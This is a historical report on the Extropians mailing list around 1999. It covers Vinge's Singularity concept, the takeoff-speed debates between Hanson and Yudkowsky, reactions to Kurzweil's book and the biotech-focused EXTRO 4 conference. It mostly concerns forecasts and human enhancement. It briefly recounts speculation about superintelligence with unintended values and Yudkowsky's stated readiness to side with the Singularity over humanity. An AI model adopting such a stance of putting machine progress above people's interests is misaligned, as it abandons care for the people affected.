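# The Extropians Mailing List in 1999: EXTRO 4, The Age of Spiritual Machines and the Dispute over the Singularity

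## The Extropians list and its ideas at the start of 1999

The Extropians list was an e-mail discussion list for transhumanists, people who want to use science and technology to overcome human biological limits. It belonged to the Extropy Institute, a small American non-profit that the British-born philosopher Max More had founded with Tom Bell. Subscribers discussed life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later), space, libertarian politics and machine intelligence. In the late 1990s, several people who later shaped thinking about AI argued there about whether machines smarter than people would arrive suddenly, and about what should come first.

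### The list and its members

According to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay on the movement, More and a friend printed 50 copies of the first issue of their magazine *Extropy* in 1988; the e-mail list followed in 1991 and the first EXTRO conference in 1994. A reporter for The Observer (1995) met a roomful of Extropians in a Californian apartment and described a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians.

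At first the list was private and subscribers paid for it. Greg Burch, a lawyer and a director of the institute, recalled that most of them knew one another offline. According to Burch (1998), the institute dropped the fee about three years before he wrote, and strangers joined. His notice, *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*, banned insults and "flame wars" and set up a complaints procedure, with appeals to a panel of ordinary members.

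An older rule against debating the basics had more effect on the arguments about AI. According to the list's welcome message, which its manager reposted in McFadzean (1996), *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, newcomers who argued for dying a natural death at sixty could expect to be refuted and then ignored. The disputes of 1999 were therefore among people who already agreed that going beyond the human condition was desirable, and an outright case against trying was unlikely to receive much discussion.

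An official count that Wilson (1994) forwarded to a cryptography list shows 24 messages from 21 people in late May and early June 1994, about three a day. Between 22 August 1998 and 16 June 1999, the archive's message numbers rise by some 12,400, or roughly 40 a day, more than ten times the earlier rate. In *Improving the Extropians list* (1999), More complained that excellent content was "buried under piles of low value verbiage", and Ust (1999), in *Re: Improving the Extropians list*, proposed a cap of three posts a day for each subscriber. In *META: New horizons for the Extropians list* (1999), More raised the possibility of shutting the list while the institute rethought its purpose. Some of this discontent was nostalgia, and a post of 18 June 1999 reminded the complainers that the list of the early 1990s had also suffered from quarrelsome and ill-informed subscribers.

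A few regulars wrote many of the posts about AI. They included More and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught programmer of nineteen who meant to build an AI. Robin Hanson was an economist on a health-policy fellowship at Berkeley, and Hal Finney was a programmer who later became one of the first users of Bitcoin. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist in training, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, were Swedish. Damien Sullivan posted from a Caltech address. Billy Brown and den Otter, who gave no fuller name, left few records outside their posts, but both argued at length with Yudkowsky in 1999. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports a new online debate about AI among More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky.

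### The archive as evidence

The public archive begins in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server and More reposted *The Extropian Principles* (1996) to mark the move. It lacks the list's first five years. More said in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* (1996) that no archive of those years existed. He seems to have meant a public one, since he wrote in *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)* that he had almost all the old messages and that someone would have to ask their writers for permission to release them.

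The same confusion returned in June 1999. Harvey Newstrom, who remembered when subscribers paid for the list, wrote that nobody had archived the messages from that period. Yudkowsky compared the loss, in capital letters, to the burning of the library of Alexandria, and More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax, because the messages did exist. Newstrom's remark survives as a quotation in Yudkowsky's reply (1999), and other messages also survive only as quotations in replies. The list's rules called for quoting no more than a couple of lines, so usually only a fragment of such a message remains, often chosen by an opponent.

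The surviving archive still holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, according to *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list*. Some message dates are wrong. The index page *Extropians*, for a folder from August 2000, lists 1,633 messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036. The archive also has a bias that repairing the files could not remove, because the posts are public, a handful of confident people wrote a great many of them, and the rules sent personal quarrels off the list. The posts are good evidence of what those people argued, but not of what the silent majority of subscribers believed.

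### The Extropian Principles

An Extropian, in the sense that matters here, is a follower of More's philosophy of continual self-improvement through reason and technology. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, version 3.0, explained "extropy" as a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve, and set out seven principles:

1. Perpetual progress: seeking more intelligence, an indefinite lifespan and an end to fixed limits.
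2. Self-transformation: improving oneself by critical thought and experiment.
3. Practical optimism: acting on positive expectations.
4. Intelligent technology: using technology as a means of passing natural limits.
5. Open society: free speech, the rule of law and decentralised power.
6. Self-direction: individual freedom, with responsibility for the results.
7. Rational thinking: preferring reason and criticism to faith.

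Max More deliberately tied the principles to no particular technology. They do not settle whether an Extropian should build an AI, but they are hard to reconcile with some ways of building one. Under self-direction, people decide for themselves how to change or whether to stay as they are, and More rejected coercion even for "the good of the whole". A single machine that remade everyone's circumstances at once would leave little of that choice. It would also fit poorly with the open-society principle, since More distrusted central control by experts and wanted many experiments running side by side, with institutions improved piecemeal.

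Practical optimism is the principle most relevant to the later dispute, and both sides could quote More on it. He contrasted it with faith, which he described as confidence that some outside force, "whether God, State, or even extraterrestrials", will solve our problems. He thought such confidence made people passive. An Extropian could easily add a superintelligent machine to the list. But More also praised surging ahead and scorned timidity in the document, and someone working hard to build that machine could hardly be called passive.

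### The Singularity and the list's vocabulary

The word "Singularity" came to the list from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and our old models of the world stop working. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

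Vinge argued by analogy that progress would speed up. Natural selection solves problems by trying things out in the world over generations, but people can simulate them in their heads thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations faster still would speed up progress again, including progress in designing even better minds. The statistician I. J. Good had called this an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Vinge also distinguished weak superhumanity, a human-like mind running at high speed, from strong superhumanity, which is better in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight.

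Posters on the list commonly used several other terms. A seed AI is an AI designed to improve its own design repeatedly; it can start well below human level. A Power, a term from Vinge's novels, is a vastly superhuman mind; posters also wrote SI, for superintelligence. Uploading means copying a human mind into a computer and running it there. Nanotechnology, in the sense that the engineer Eric Drexler had popularized, means building things molecule by molecule with tiny machines, and nanowar is war with the weapons such machines could make. Yudkowsky expected nanowar to become possible before AI did.

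Intelligence augmentation, or IA, means raising human intelligence with drugs, implants, genetics or software rather than building a separate machine. Vinge, who used the word "amplification", thought IA was probably easier because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in humans. He had hoped to find it safer too, but could not quite conclude that it was, because augmented individuals might form "a rather sinister elite" and a mind built from scratch might be gentler than one descended from predators.

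Later writers use "fast takeoff" to mean that machines go from roughly human to far superhuman intelligence in a short time; Vinge's phrase in 1998 was "hard takeoff". People who expected change to spread through an economy, or to come through step-by-step improvement of human beings, had no common name. This report calls them "gradualists" for convenience, though they were never a party. "Singularitarian" did become something like a party name when Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularitarians policy*, used it for people trying to bring the Singularity about, which he himself was trying to do as fast as possible. How fast change will come is a separate question from what to build first, so a person could expect a sudden takeoff and still oppose building AI before other things.

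### The discussion of September 1998

Hanson thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much for anyone to test the idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it, among them Good, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. The written comments came from More, Bostrom, Sandberg, Sullivan, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself, along with outsiders such as the novelist David Brin. From 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list, where Finney was active.

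Hanson disputed the claim that smarter minds would make still smarter minds ever faster. He argued that engineers take the easy gains first, so later ones are harder to find. People who find the claim obvious, he suggested, picture an engineer redesigning itself to be 1% smarter and assume that the next 1% is no harder to find. Schooling makes students better learners without setting off an intelligence explosion, and computer tools had made chip designers far more productive without speeding up chip improvement. In an economy, a one-time gain in thinking speed brings a one-time jump in output, not permanently faster growth. Hanson also rejected Vinge's comparison of humans facing posthumans to goldfish facing humans, because people can grasp abstractions and goldfish cannot. He therefore expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee, with no point beyond which people could foresee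 nothing.

More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he questioned whether it could then make itself far more intelligent. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make themselves drastically smarter, and he saw no reason why a machine of the same ability should do better. Even a sudden superintelligence, he argued, would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms. Businesses, for example, had owned computers for decades before productivity visibly rose. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", though he allowed that mature nanotechnology and robotics would remove much of the physical delay if they came first.

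Bostrom separated three claims that were all called the Singularity: that progress becomes almost vertical, that superintelligence arises, and that nothing beyond that point can be predicted. Unlike the gradualists, he was willing to entertain the first two together, but he argued against the third. He thought a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it, so anyone who knew those values could predict a good deal about the world it would make. It might want only to turn the universe into park benches, if somebody foolishly built it that way. He conceded that a serious mistake could leave it with values nobody intended. If the future were unknowable, trying to steer towards a good one would be pointless.

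Once the discussion opened to the whole list, Hanson went after an essay in which Yudkowsky had illustrated explosive growth with a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that computers as capable as people do the research that makes computers faster, and that each doubling of speed takes them two years of their own subjective time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

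2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which computing power is, on paper, infinite. Hanson asked what the speed of research was supposed to depend on. If on the whole of human thought, then the tripling of world population since 1930 should have shortened the doubling time, and it had not. If on the number of people in hardware research, then doubling their number next year should halve the doubling time, which he thought nobody would expect. Sullivan added that the loop was already running, since engineers used each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why that gave exponential growth, but not why it should turn explosive.

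Yudkowsky replied that the calculation was only an illustration and left out the improvement he cared about, which was in the quality of minds rather than their speed. This was a fair answer to Hanson's examples, which all concern human brains of unchanging design, but neither man had data on what better minds could do. Yudkowsky was confident anyway. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a transhuman AI running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

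Finney took a middle position, suggesting that the total power of computers might soon far exceed that of human brains and increase problem-solving along with it. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument and got a doubling time of about two years, but he was not sure that was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. Sandberg, in his written comment, addressed a different worry, that one small group might get far ahead of everyone else. He thought this unlikely because advanced projects need specialists in many fields and rivals would be working from much the same research.

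In a summary of his views posted on 16 September, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence is plausible if progress continues for some years, and the progress that follows will be harder to understand than any before. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff through widely distributed computing. The next most likely was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software. The summary disappointed Hanson, his host, who gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed but would not defend them. The question of pace was still unsettled at the start of 1999, when members were beginning to read Ray Kurzweil's new book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

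Participants had said much less about what anyone should build. Max More thought superintelligence would most likely come from closer integration of humans and machines, which would spread it widely. Yudkowsky had written in his comment that a quick Singularity through AI would spare the world the dangers of a long approach, including nanowar, and that he would side with the Singularity if he had to choose between it and humanity.

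## Kurzweil's book and the argument over how fast change would come

Ray Kurzweil was an American inventor who had built a reading machine for the blind, music synthesizers and speech recognition software. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came out in the winter of 1998–99. In it he argued that computers would match human intelligence within a few decades and that people would then merge with them. The Extropians had discussed most of these ideas for years, but Kurzweil wrote for general readers and predicted when the changes would happen.

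### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil based his forecasts on what he called the law of accelerating returns. As he later restated it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), an evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the best products of one stage to make the next. He counted technology as such a process, a continuation of biological evolution. He added that people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth itself grows. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits. Kurzweil held that another method then replaces it and growth continues.

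Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but Kurzweil's line bent upwards. Computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. In his view, Moore's Law, the regular shrinking of transistors, was only the latest of five technologies to sustain this growth. He expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 but the growth to continue.

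From computers he generalized to technical progress as a whole, whose rate he thought was doubling every decade. If the first decade of the century counts as ten years at twice the rate of 2000, the second at four times that rate and so on, the century contains

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

of progress at the rate of 2000, in line with his claim that it would see about 20,000 years' worth. The chart of computers at least has measurements behind it. "Progress" has no comparable unit, and the 20,000 years follow entirely from the doubling he assumed.

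In the last part of the book Kurzweil described the world at four dates:

- 2009: a $1,000 computer performs about a trillion calculations a second, and telephones translate speech from one language to another.
- 2019: a $1,000 computer matches the processing power of the human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations a second.
- 2029: $1,000 buys the power of about a thousand brains. Machines claim to be conscious, and people largely believe them.
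- 2099: no clear line remains between humans and computers, and most conscious beings have no permanent body.

Kurzweil expected the merger to happen in steps. In an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* (1999), he said he expected most people to have neural implants in the 2020s. He thought it would be possible by 2029 to scan a brain closely enough to re-create its workings in a computer, and that this would be routine by 2040. The person, "or at least a very good copy", would then wake up in the machine. He declined to say whether such a machine would really be conscious, and thought people would settle the question politically.

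Kurzweil's main forecast about AI was that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. At the end of 2026, AI systems prove major theorems and write much of the software at the companies that build them, though they are still uneven at open-ended research. The date looks far more reasonable now than it did to most readers in 1999. His other forecasts have a poorer record. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that volunteers found his predictions for 2009 about evenly divided between right and wrong, but judged more than half of those for 2019 strongly wrong.

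### How the list received the book

The book came up on the list in November 1998, when a subscriber forwarded a Forbes interview in which Kurzweil said that intelligent machines would eventually hold all the political power, and that humanity would continue by merging with them. Finney (1998) replied in *Immortality at last Ray Kurzweil's new book is a real stunner* that these ideas were very similar to those of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had given the keynote at the first EXTRO conference. He found it "amazing to see these ideas beginning to enter the mainstream". Moravec also had a new book out, *Robot*, and three months later Casti (1999) reviewed both books together in *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left* for the journal Nature.

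On 20 January 1999 Kurzweil gave a short talk at a San Francisco bookshop, and at least two members of the list went. Mike Linksvayer (1999) reported that he had covered "the usual stuff (superintelligences, uploading, nanotech)". Kurzweil told the story of the inventor of chess, who asked a king for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The king notices little until about halfway across the board, and Kurzweil thought computing had reached the same point. When someone objected that AI was widely considered a failure, he answered that systems of hand-written rules had fallen short of their early claims and that neural networks, which learn from training, were the better approach. That answer has held up well. Linksvayer had not read the book and doubted that he would, but he recommended it to newcomers based on the talk.

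Damien Sullivan, who had been in the same audience, was less satisfied. Kurzweil had said that computing power now doubled every year and had talked about the computers of 2050. That meant about 50 more doublings, compared with 32 in the whole past century by Kurzweil's own count. Fifty doublings multiply computing power by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, for the same money. Sullivan also noted that nobody had asked about the exponentially rising cost of research and manufacture, and pointed out that chip plants were getting more and more expensive.

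Hal Finney attacked Kurzweil's graph, which the writer Damien Broderick had suggested was probably one of Moravec's. Finney noticed in Moravec's commentary that the machines on the graph formed a wide band in earlier decades, with fast and slow ones together, but that competition had driven out the slow ones by the 1990s. Losing the bottom of the band could by itself make the curve seem to bend upwards. Finney thought that with the missing machines put back, the data would fit slow growth until 1940, fast growth until 1960 and a steady, slightly lower rate since then. He called such extrapolations "worthless" in any case, because nearly every technology had grown exponentially for a while and then met a limit. Kurzweil's own selection of 49 famous machines may have given his chart a similar weakness.

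More had already finished the book and recommended it highly. He thought it did an excellent job on computing, though it did not cover everything that interested transhumanists. He also enjoyed the haiku that Kurzweil's poetry program had written. The thread then turned to whether companies hold back inventions to protect their profits. Billy Brown thought competition would usually prevent this.

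In March 1999 More forwarded a newspaper article with a better economic objection, *When humans are obsolete* (Miller, 1999). It described a symposium at Indiana University on the new books by Kurzweil, Moravec and Neil Gershenfeld of MIT. The symposium's organizer, Rob Kling, asked where superintelligent machines were supposed to come from: "Do they grow, do they spring up or are they built by companies?" He said that companies wanted machines for specific jobs and that demand for general intelligence was low. Kling was right to ask who would pay, but he misjudged the market, since general-purpose models are now the main product of the leading AI companies.

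The list seems to have had few longer discussions of the book. A member named Shaun Russell announced a lengthy review only in the autumn of 2000, and Michael LaTorra's one quibble with it was that Kurzweil had in fact mentioned cryonics. No 1999 comment by Yudkowsky on the book has come to light. In the thread that More's article started, Yudkowsky defended a different opinion, that no computation could produce consciousness, and declined to debate it at length. The lack of argument is not very surprising, since most members already accepted Kurzweil's general picture, and those who cared about the pace of change had argued about it with Vinge a few months earlier.

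### When computers do the research

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy one human brain's worth of computing in 2019 and a thousand brains' worth in 2029. That is ten doublings in ten years, the pace he thought computers had already reached in 1999. His dates did not depend on machines speeding up research, since his timetable has computing power growing at the same pace after machines overtake the human brain.

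Yudkowsky eventually made this his chief complaint. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that Kurzweil applied the word "Singularity" to "the ordinary progress of technology". He had once asked Kurzweil why AIs that thought a million times faster than people would not speed technology up. By his account, Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's Law to stay on course. The complaint is a little unfair to Kurzweil, whose 2001 essay describes a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who do a millennium's work in a year and then improve their own minds. But Kurzweil never adjusted his predicted dates to account for this effect.

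By 1999 Yudkowsky had his own way of making the point. His favourite question, he told the list that June, was what happens to the eighteen-month doubling of computing power when computers are doing the research. It came from his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, had announced to the list. In September 1998 Hanson had criticized a version with a two-year doubling. If the first doubling takes eighteen months instead, and each one after that half as long as the last, computing power becomes infinite on paper after three years rather than four:

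18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months.

The calculation assumes that computers are already as good at research as people and do all of it, and that each doubling needs the same amount of thought as the one before. It also assumes that only thinking takes time, so nobody ever waits for an experiment, a factory or a loan. Finally, it assumes that the researchers move to the new hardware at once and that physics never sets a limit.

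Sullivan aimed his cost objection at Kurzweil, but it also undermines the assumption that every doubling needs the same amount of work. If research gets harder, so that each doubling takes *r* times as much work as the last, each calendar interval is *r*/2 times as long as the one before. For *r* below 2, the intervals add up to 18 / (1 − *r*/2) months. With *r* = 1.5, the total rises from three years to six. With *r* = 2, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and computing power keeps doubling every eighteen months.

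Chip plants raise a separate difficulty, because fast thinking alone does not build them. Suppose construction takes 6 of the first 18 months and nobody can shorten it. The doublings then take 18, 12, 9 and 7.5 months, and so on, approaching six. Computing power would still grow very fast, but it would never become infinite. If each plant costs more than the last, someone also has to pay for it, so the growth of the rest of the economy matters too.

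These values are only illustrations, and the argument in 1998 had lacked real ones. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) had asked the list for figures on how many people worked in hardware research. He also doubted that a crowd of people working on computers around 1700 would have achieved much.

Yudkowsky told Hanson that the series was only an illustration. He granted that the endless eighteen-month doubling was "not justified", but called the example a least-case argument that progress would no longer move at a human pace even if machines were only faster than people and no smarter. He was still proud of the infinity, and in *Whose fault are the infinities?* (Yudkowsky, 1999) he asked whether anyone had suggested it before him.

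Some readers took the arithmetic literally. In 2001 Charles Hixson took that March as the start of the series, added three years and concluded that the curve would go vertical in March 2004. Yudkowsky told him that it was "a metaphor, not a projection" and that the count could begin only once AIs did research as well as people do. After that he expected a couple of weeks to be enough, because such an AI could improve its own software and take over more of the existing hardware. That would avoid the need for new chip plants, but software improvements might also become harder to find, which was Hanson's general objection in 1998.

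In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky accepted part of the case against his example. He wrote that computing power was probably not limiting research at the chip maker Intel, and that much better computers might shorten the doubling time from eighteen months to seventeen. But those computers would be tools for human engineers, whereas his original question was about computers that replace them.

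### Lone minds and economies

Hanson also objected to the idea of a single mind making a better one. At EXTRO 3, held in San Jose in August 1997, he sat on a panel called "AI Onset: Continuity or Singularity?" with Marvin Minsky, Carl Feynman, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle and Peter Voss. Lee Daniel Crocker recalled on the list in June 1999 that nearly everyone accepted Feynman's model, in which an intelligent being invents a more intelligent one, which invents another. Only Hanson objected, saying that people do not create things in isolation and that "economies create things". Crocker, who shared Hanson's doubts, added that a Singularity might still happen once the whole economy could double in a short time.

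Hanson's point applies to any machine that is supposed to improve itself without help. A chip designer depends on suppliers, instruments, specialists in other fields and customers who pay for the previous chip. A machine with the designer's abilities would need them too, so its progress would depend on theirs.

Yudkowsky answered that it depends on the analogy one chooses. If the Singularity resembles a very large technological advance, like the change between the years 1000 and 2000, one should expect strong positive feedback and a shorter doubling time. If it resembles a step in evolution, like the one from Neanderthals to Cro-Magnons, one should expect far stronger feedback and a future nobody can foresee. He thought people relied on an economy because it now accomplishes more than any one person can, but that a transhuman might not need one. He gave the example of Moravec's "bush" robot,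 which he described as an economy in itself because its limbs branch repeatedly into billions of tiny fingers. He added that if a transhuman could start the feedback alone, an economy of transhumans would just make it faster.

The last step assumes that one mind could start the process alone, which Hanson denied. The evolutionary analogy allows for better brains, not just more of them, but it provides little evidence about speed. Cro-Magnons took tens of thousands of years to get from stone tools to computers, and they did it by trading and learning from one another.

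Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views were closer than this suggests. Yudkowsky placed the two of them at opposite ends of the list's spectrum, but thought an ordinary person would hardly notice the difference, since both expected gigantic upheavals. He had a point, because in 1998 Hanson had modelled an economy in which uploaded minds could do skilled work and found that it might double in size within months.

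### Kurzweil and the Extropians after 1999

In April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford University on whether spiritual robots would replace humanity by 2100. Kurzweil and Moravec expected machines to reach human intelligence fairly soon, while the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza expected it to take much longer. Holland compared AI to fusion power, which decades of spending had not delivered because the theory was not good enough. Kurzweil said that something like Moore's Law also held for software. When Holland asked why, Kurzweil mentioned only better programming tools, which was weak support for the claim because his chart measured hardware.

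Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, used the symposium to argue for giving up the most dangerous technologies altogether. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) had written that his anxiety began the day he met Kurzweil at a conference in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil's forecasts alarmed him because he took them seriously.

The Extropians invited Kurzweil to join them. According to the Extropy Institute, he gave the keynote, "The Singularity Is Near", at EXTRO 5 in San Jose in June 2001, and his website was one of the sponsors. Yudkowsky spoke on a panel there about making superintelligence friendly. In 2004 Kurzweil was a keynote contributor to the institute's online summit in defence of biotechnology.

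In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More and Kurzweil (2002) discussed whether the Singularity would be a wall that nobody could see past, a world ruled by superintelligent AIs, or a gentler surge into a posthuman era. More had used the word "surge" in arguing against Vinge in 1998. He also worried about people who would simply wait for the Singularity as others wait for the Rapture.

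## EXTRO 4 and the case for improving human beings

Kurzweil's book brought the idea of intelligent machines to general readers in 1999, but the Extropy Institute's conference that year was about biology. EXTRO 4, "Biotech Futures", took place on 7 and 8 August on the Clark Kerr Campus of the University of California, Berkeley. Speakers discussed life extension and genetic engineering, which would change people directly. In the weeks before the conference, members of the list argued over whether improving people should come before building an AI.

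### The conference

Earlier EXTRO conferences covered a wide range of subjects. EXTRO 3, for example, gave one day to the body and brain and the other to computers, communications and the economy. The Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*, a record of these events, describes EXTRO 4 as more focused. The sessions covered life extension, genetic engineering and the transhumanist movement itself. The record lists about fifteen talks and only three panels, although it also says that most sessions were debates or panels.

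By May, More had signed up several scientists from outside the usual circle and hoped the event would bring Extropian thinking into the mainstream, as he announced in *Extro 4/Biotech Futures* (1999). Judith Campisi, who led a research group on ageing and cancer at the national laboratory in Berkeley, spoke on cell senescence, in which a cell permanently stops dividing but stays alive. In 1995 she and her colleagues had reported that such cells build up in ageing human skin. Roy Walford of UCLA spoke on caloric restriction, a diet with enough nutrients but far fewer calories than usual. The diet lengthens the lives of mice and rats, and Walford followed it himself.

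Calvin Harley was chief scientist of Geron, a company in Menlo Park. His subject was telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the ends of chromosomes. In most human cells these ends shorten at each division until the cell stops dividing. In 1998 Geron's scientists and colleagues in Texas had reported that cells given the enzyme kept dividing well past their normal limit. His title also mentioned stem cells and nuclear reprogramming, in which an egg returns the nucleus of an adult cell to an embryonic state, as in the cloning of Dolly the sheep.

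Cynthia Kenyon of the University of California, San Francisco, studied *C. elegans*, a worm one millimetre long. She had found in 1993 that a mutation in a single gene roughly doubled the worm's lifespan, and her talk was about the hormones that control its ageing. John Campbell of UCLA discussed germline engineering, which means changing the genes of eggs, sperm or early embryos so that the change reaches every cell of the future person and can pass to that person's children. One method under discussion was to add an artificial chromosome, which would carry new genes without disturbing the existing ones.

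These were serious results, but they came from worms, rodents and cells in dishes. A cell that keeps dividing does not make a person live longer, and it may become cancerous. Among the other speakers, Gregory Stock proposed milestones and prizes for research on ageing, and another session was about how scientists might pool their efforts in a "war against death".

More also wanted opposing speakers at the event. Three weeks beforehand, More (1999), in *Extro 4*, was still looking for a "Rifkinite", a follower of the biotechnology critic Jeremy Rifkin, to debate gene patents with the patent lawyer Kate Murashige. He does not seem to have found one, as the Extropy Institute lists only its co-founder Tom Bell alongside her.

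### How much AI was on the programme

EXTRO 3 had included a panel on whether AI would arrive gradually or suddenly, but it is uncertain whether EXTRO 4 had a similar one. The Extropy Institute lists a panel called "Convergent or Divergent Super-Intelligence", with Marc Stiegler, Anders Sandberg, Peter Voss and Max More, under both EXTRO 4 and EXTRO 5 (2001). Humanity+'s *Remembering Conferences on high-tech, bio-tech, and other heady things* repeats both entries, but its wording is so close that it is almost certainly a copy.

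More did not mention the panel in his announcements of 9 May, 5 July and 18 July 1999, and it fits badly with the conference's theme. Sandberg, supposedly a panellist, did not mention it in his first comments after the conference either. However, none of the announcements gave a full programme, and in May More was still inviting proposals for Saturday evening sessions, which he thought could be more forward-looking than the daytime ones. A panel on superintelligence would have suited one of those evening sessions. The most likely explanation is that somebody copied the entry from 2001 by mistake, but the 1999 and 2001 panels may have been separate events.

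More (1999), in *Extro 4/BIOTECH FUTURES*, announced that Vernor Vinge and Greg Bear, both science-fiction writers, would consider what greatly extended lives would mean, so Vinge's presence does not show that the Singularity was on the programme either. Vinge's talk was "The Near and the Far" and Bear's was "Who We Think We Are: Living Forever, Without Confusion". Robert Bradbury, a life-extension enthusiast, came closer to the list's usual subjects with a talk on what genomes, "biobots" and "nanobots" would do for medicine. Even if the panel on superintelligence took place, AI took up very little of the weekend.

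### Reactions and press

Members who wrote to the list afterwards were delighted. Sandberg came away with more notes and ideas than ever before. He thought a single theme might keep some people away but gave a deeper picture of the field, and he asked for more time for discussion. Shaun Russell rated the conference at least as highly as EXTRO 3, though he found some of the Saturday morning sessions "slightly alienating in their specialization". Both suggested a longer event, and More was already thinking about an EXTRO 5. More also told members not to publish their own recordings, because one researcher had submitted her work to a journal and feared losing the publication.

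Wired News covered the conference within days in *The High Cost of Living Forever*. Bradbury (1999) noted in *Extropy Institute in the News* that the article had left out some of the more controversial things he and others had discussed. He was unsure whether to regret this, but was pleased that the movement was "slowly becoming more mainstream".

Brian Alexander's long feature *Don't Die, Stay Pretty* followed in the January 2000 issue of Wired. Vita-More (1999), in *MEDIA*, described its opening pages for the list. A full-page picture of Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who had lived to 122, faced one of Natasha Vita-More, an artist who treated the body as a canvas and planned to live indefinitely. Campisi, Harley and Kenyon appeared in the article alongside More and Bradbury, the kind of company More had hoped the conference would provide.

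The feature also showed the distance between the scientists and the enthusiasts. Alexander described Bradbury addressing the panellists as fellow warriors in a crusade, whose enemies included "religious deathists", believers in limits to growth and the Social Security Administration. Some readers took this as mockery, but Robert Owen, a subscriber, saw no disrespect in it. Another subscriber, Geoff, complained that the magazine's online articles were far too pessimistic. One had sorted expert opinion on immortality into "Forget It, Could Be, and Can Do".

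More was less sure of living forever than some of his members. He wrote in the same discussion that he had faced the fact that he might really die, and that anyone already convinced of his own immortality had replaced Extropian thinking with dogma. Bradbury went further and thought that curing ageing was not enough. Because a body in one place can always have an accident, he expected everyone to die eventually unless they first turned themselves into something distributed.

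### A letter to Mother Nature

On the Saturday evening in Berkeley, More himself spoke about why amending the human constitution was desirable. He read a piece that he published a decade later as *A Letter to Mother Nature* (More, 2009). He was revising it at the time, so the published wording may differ a little from what the audience heard.

It takes the form of a letter from humanity to its parent. The children thank Mother Nature for language, reason and empathy, then complain politely about the workmanship. She has made them age and die just as they begin to gain wisdom, given the sharpest senses to other animals, and forgotten to supply an operating manual. They therefore intend to amend the human "constitution", a pun on the body's make-up and a country's basic law. There are seven amendments:

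1. End ageing and death, so that each person decides how long to live.
2. Extend the senses and invent new ones.
3. Enlarge working memory and raise intelligence.
4. Add a "metabrain", a network of sensors and processors that supplements the cortex, increases self-awareness and helps people to regulate their emotions.
5. Take control of the genes, repair the defects that evolution left behind, and choose the body's form and function.
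6. Reshape motives and emotions, cautiously, in ways that individuals judge healthy.
7. Go beyond purely biological bodies by integrating technology into them.

In the letter, More put biotechnology first and treated computers as parts of people. Even the metabrain was meant mainly to help its owner understand and govern himself. The letter does not mention a separate artificial mind. The outcome resembles Kurzweil's merger of people and machines, but Kurzweil predicted the merger from a trend, whereas More presented it as a choice, in keeping with his principle of self-direction.

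That choice means people would adopt different amendments at different times. When More republished the letter, a reader named Max King asked who would select those to be changed and what status ordinary humans would then have. More's answer to the first question is that individuals choose for themselves. He says little about status beyond hoping that improved individuals would build freer and more responsible societies. Vinge had been less hopeful in 1993, when he worried about an augmented elite.

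### Augmentation before AI

The letter doesn't address what to do if somebody builds a superhuman AI while people are still working on their amendments. Ten days before the conference, More had taken up that problem in a list discussion that began under the heading "longevity vs singularity". On 22 July, den Otter had attacked Yudkowsky's plan for a seed AI as reckless and proposed that people upload themselves first.

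Billy Brown answered the same day that uploading was much harder than its supporters realized. He recommended neural interfaces, which connect the brain to computers, and other brain enhancements. These would make people more intelligent long before anyone could upload a whole mind, and they would also make uploading gradual. People would move one function after another into software. By the time a complete upload was possible, many people's minds would already be running mostly outside their skulls, and the brain would be one of several specialized devices they used.

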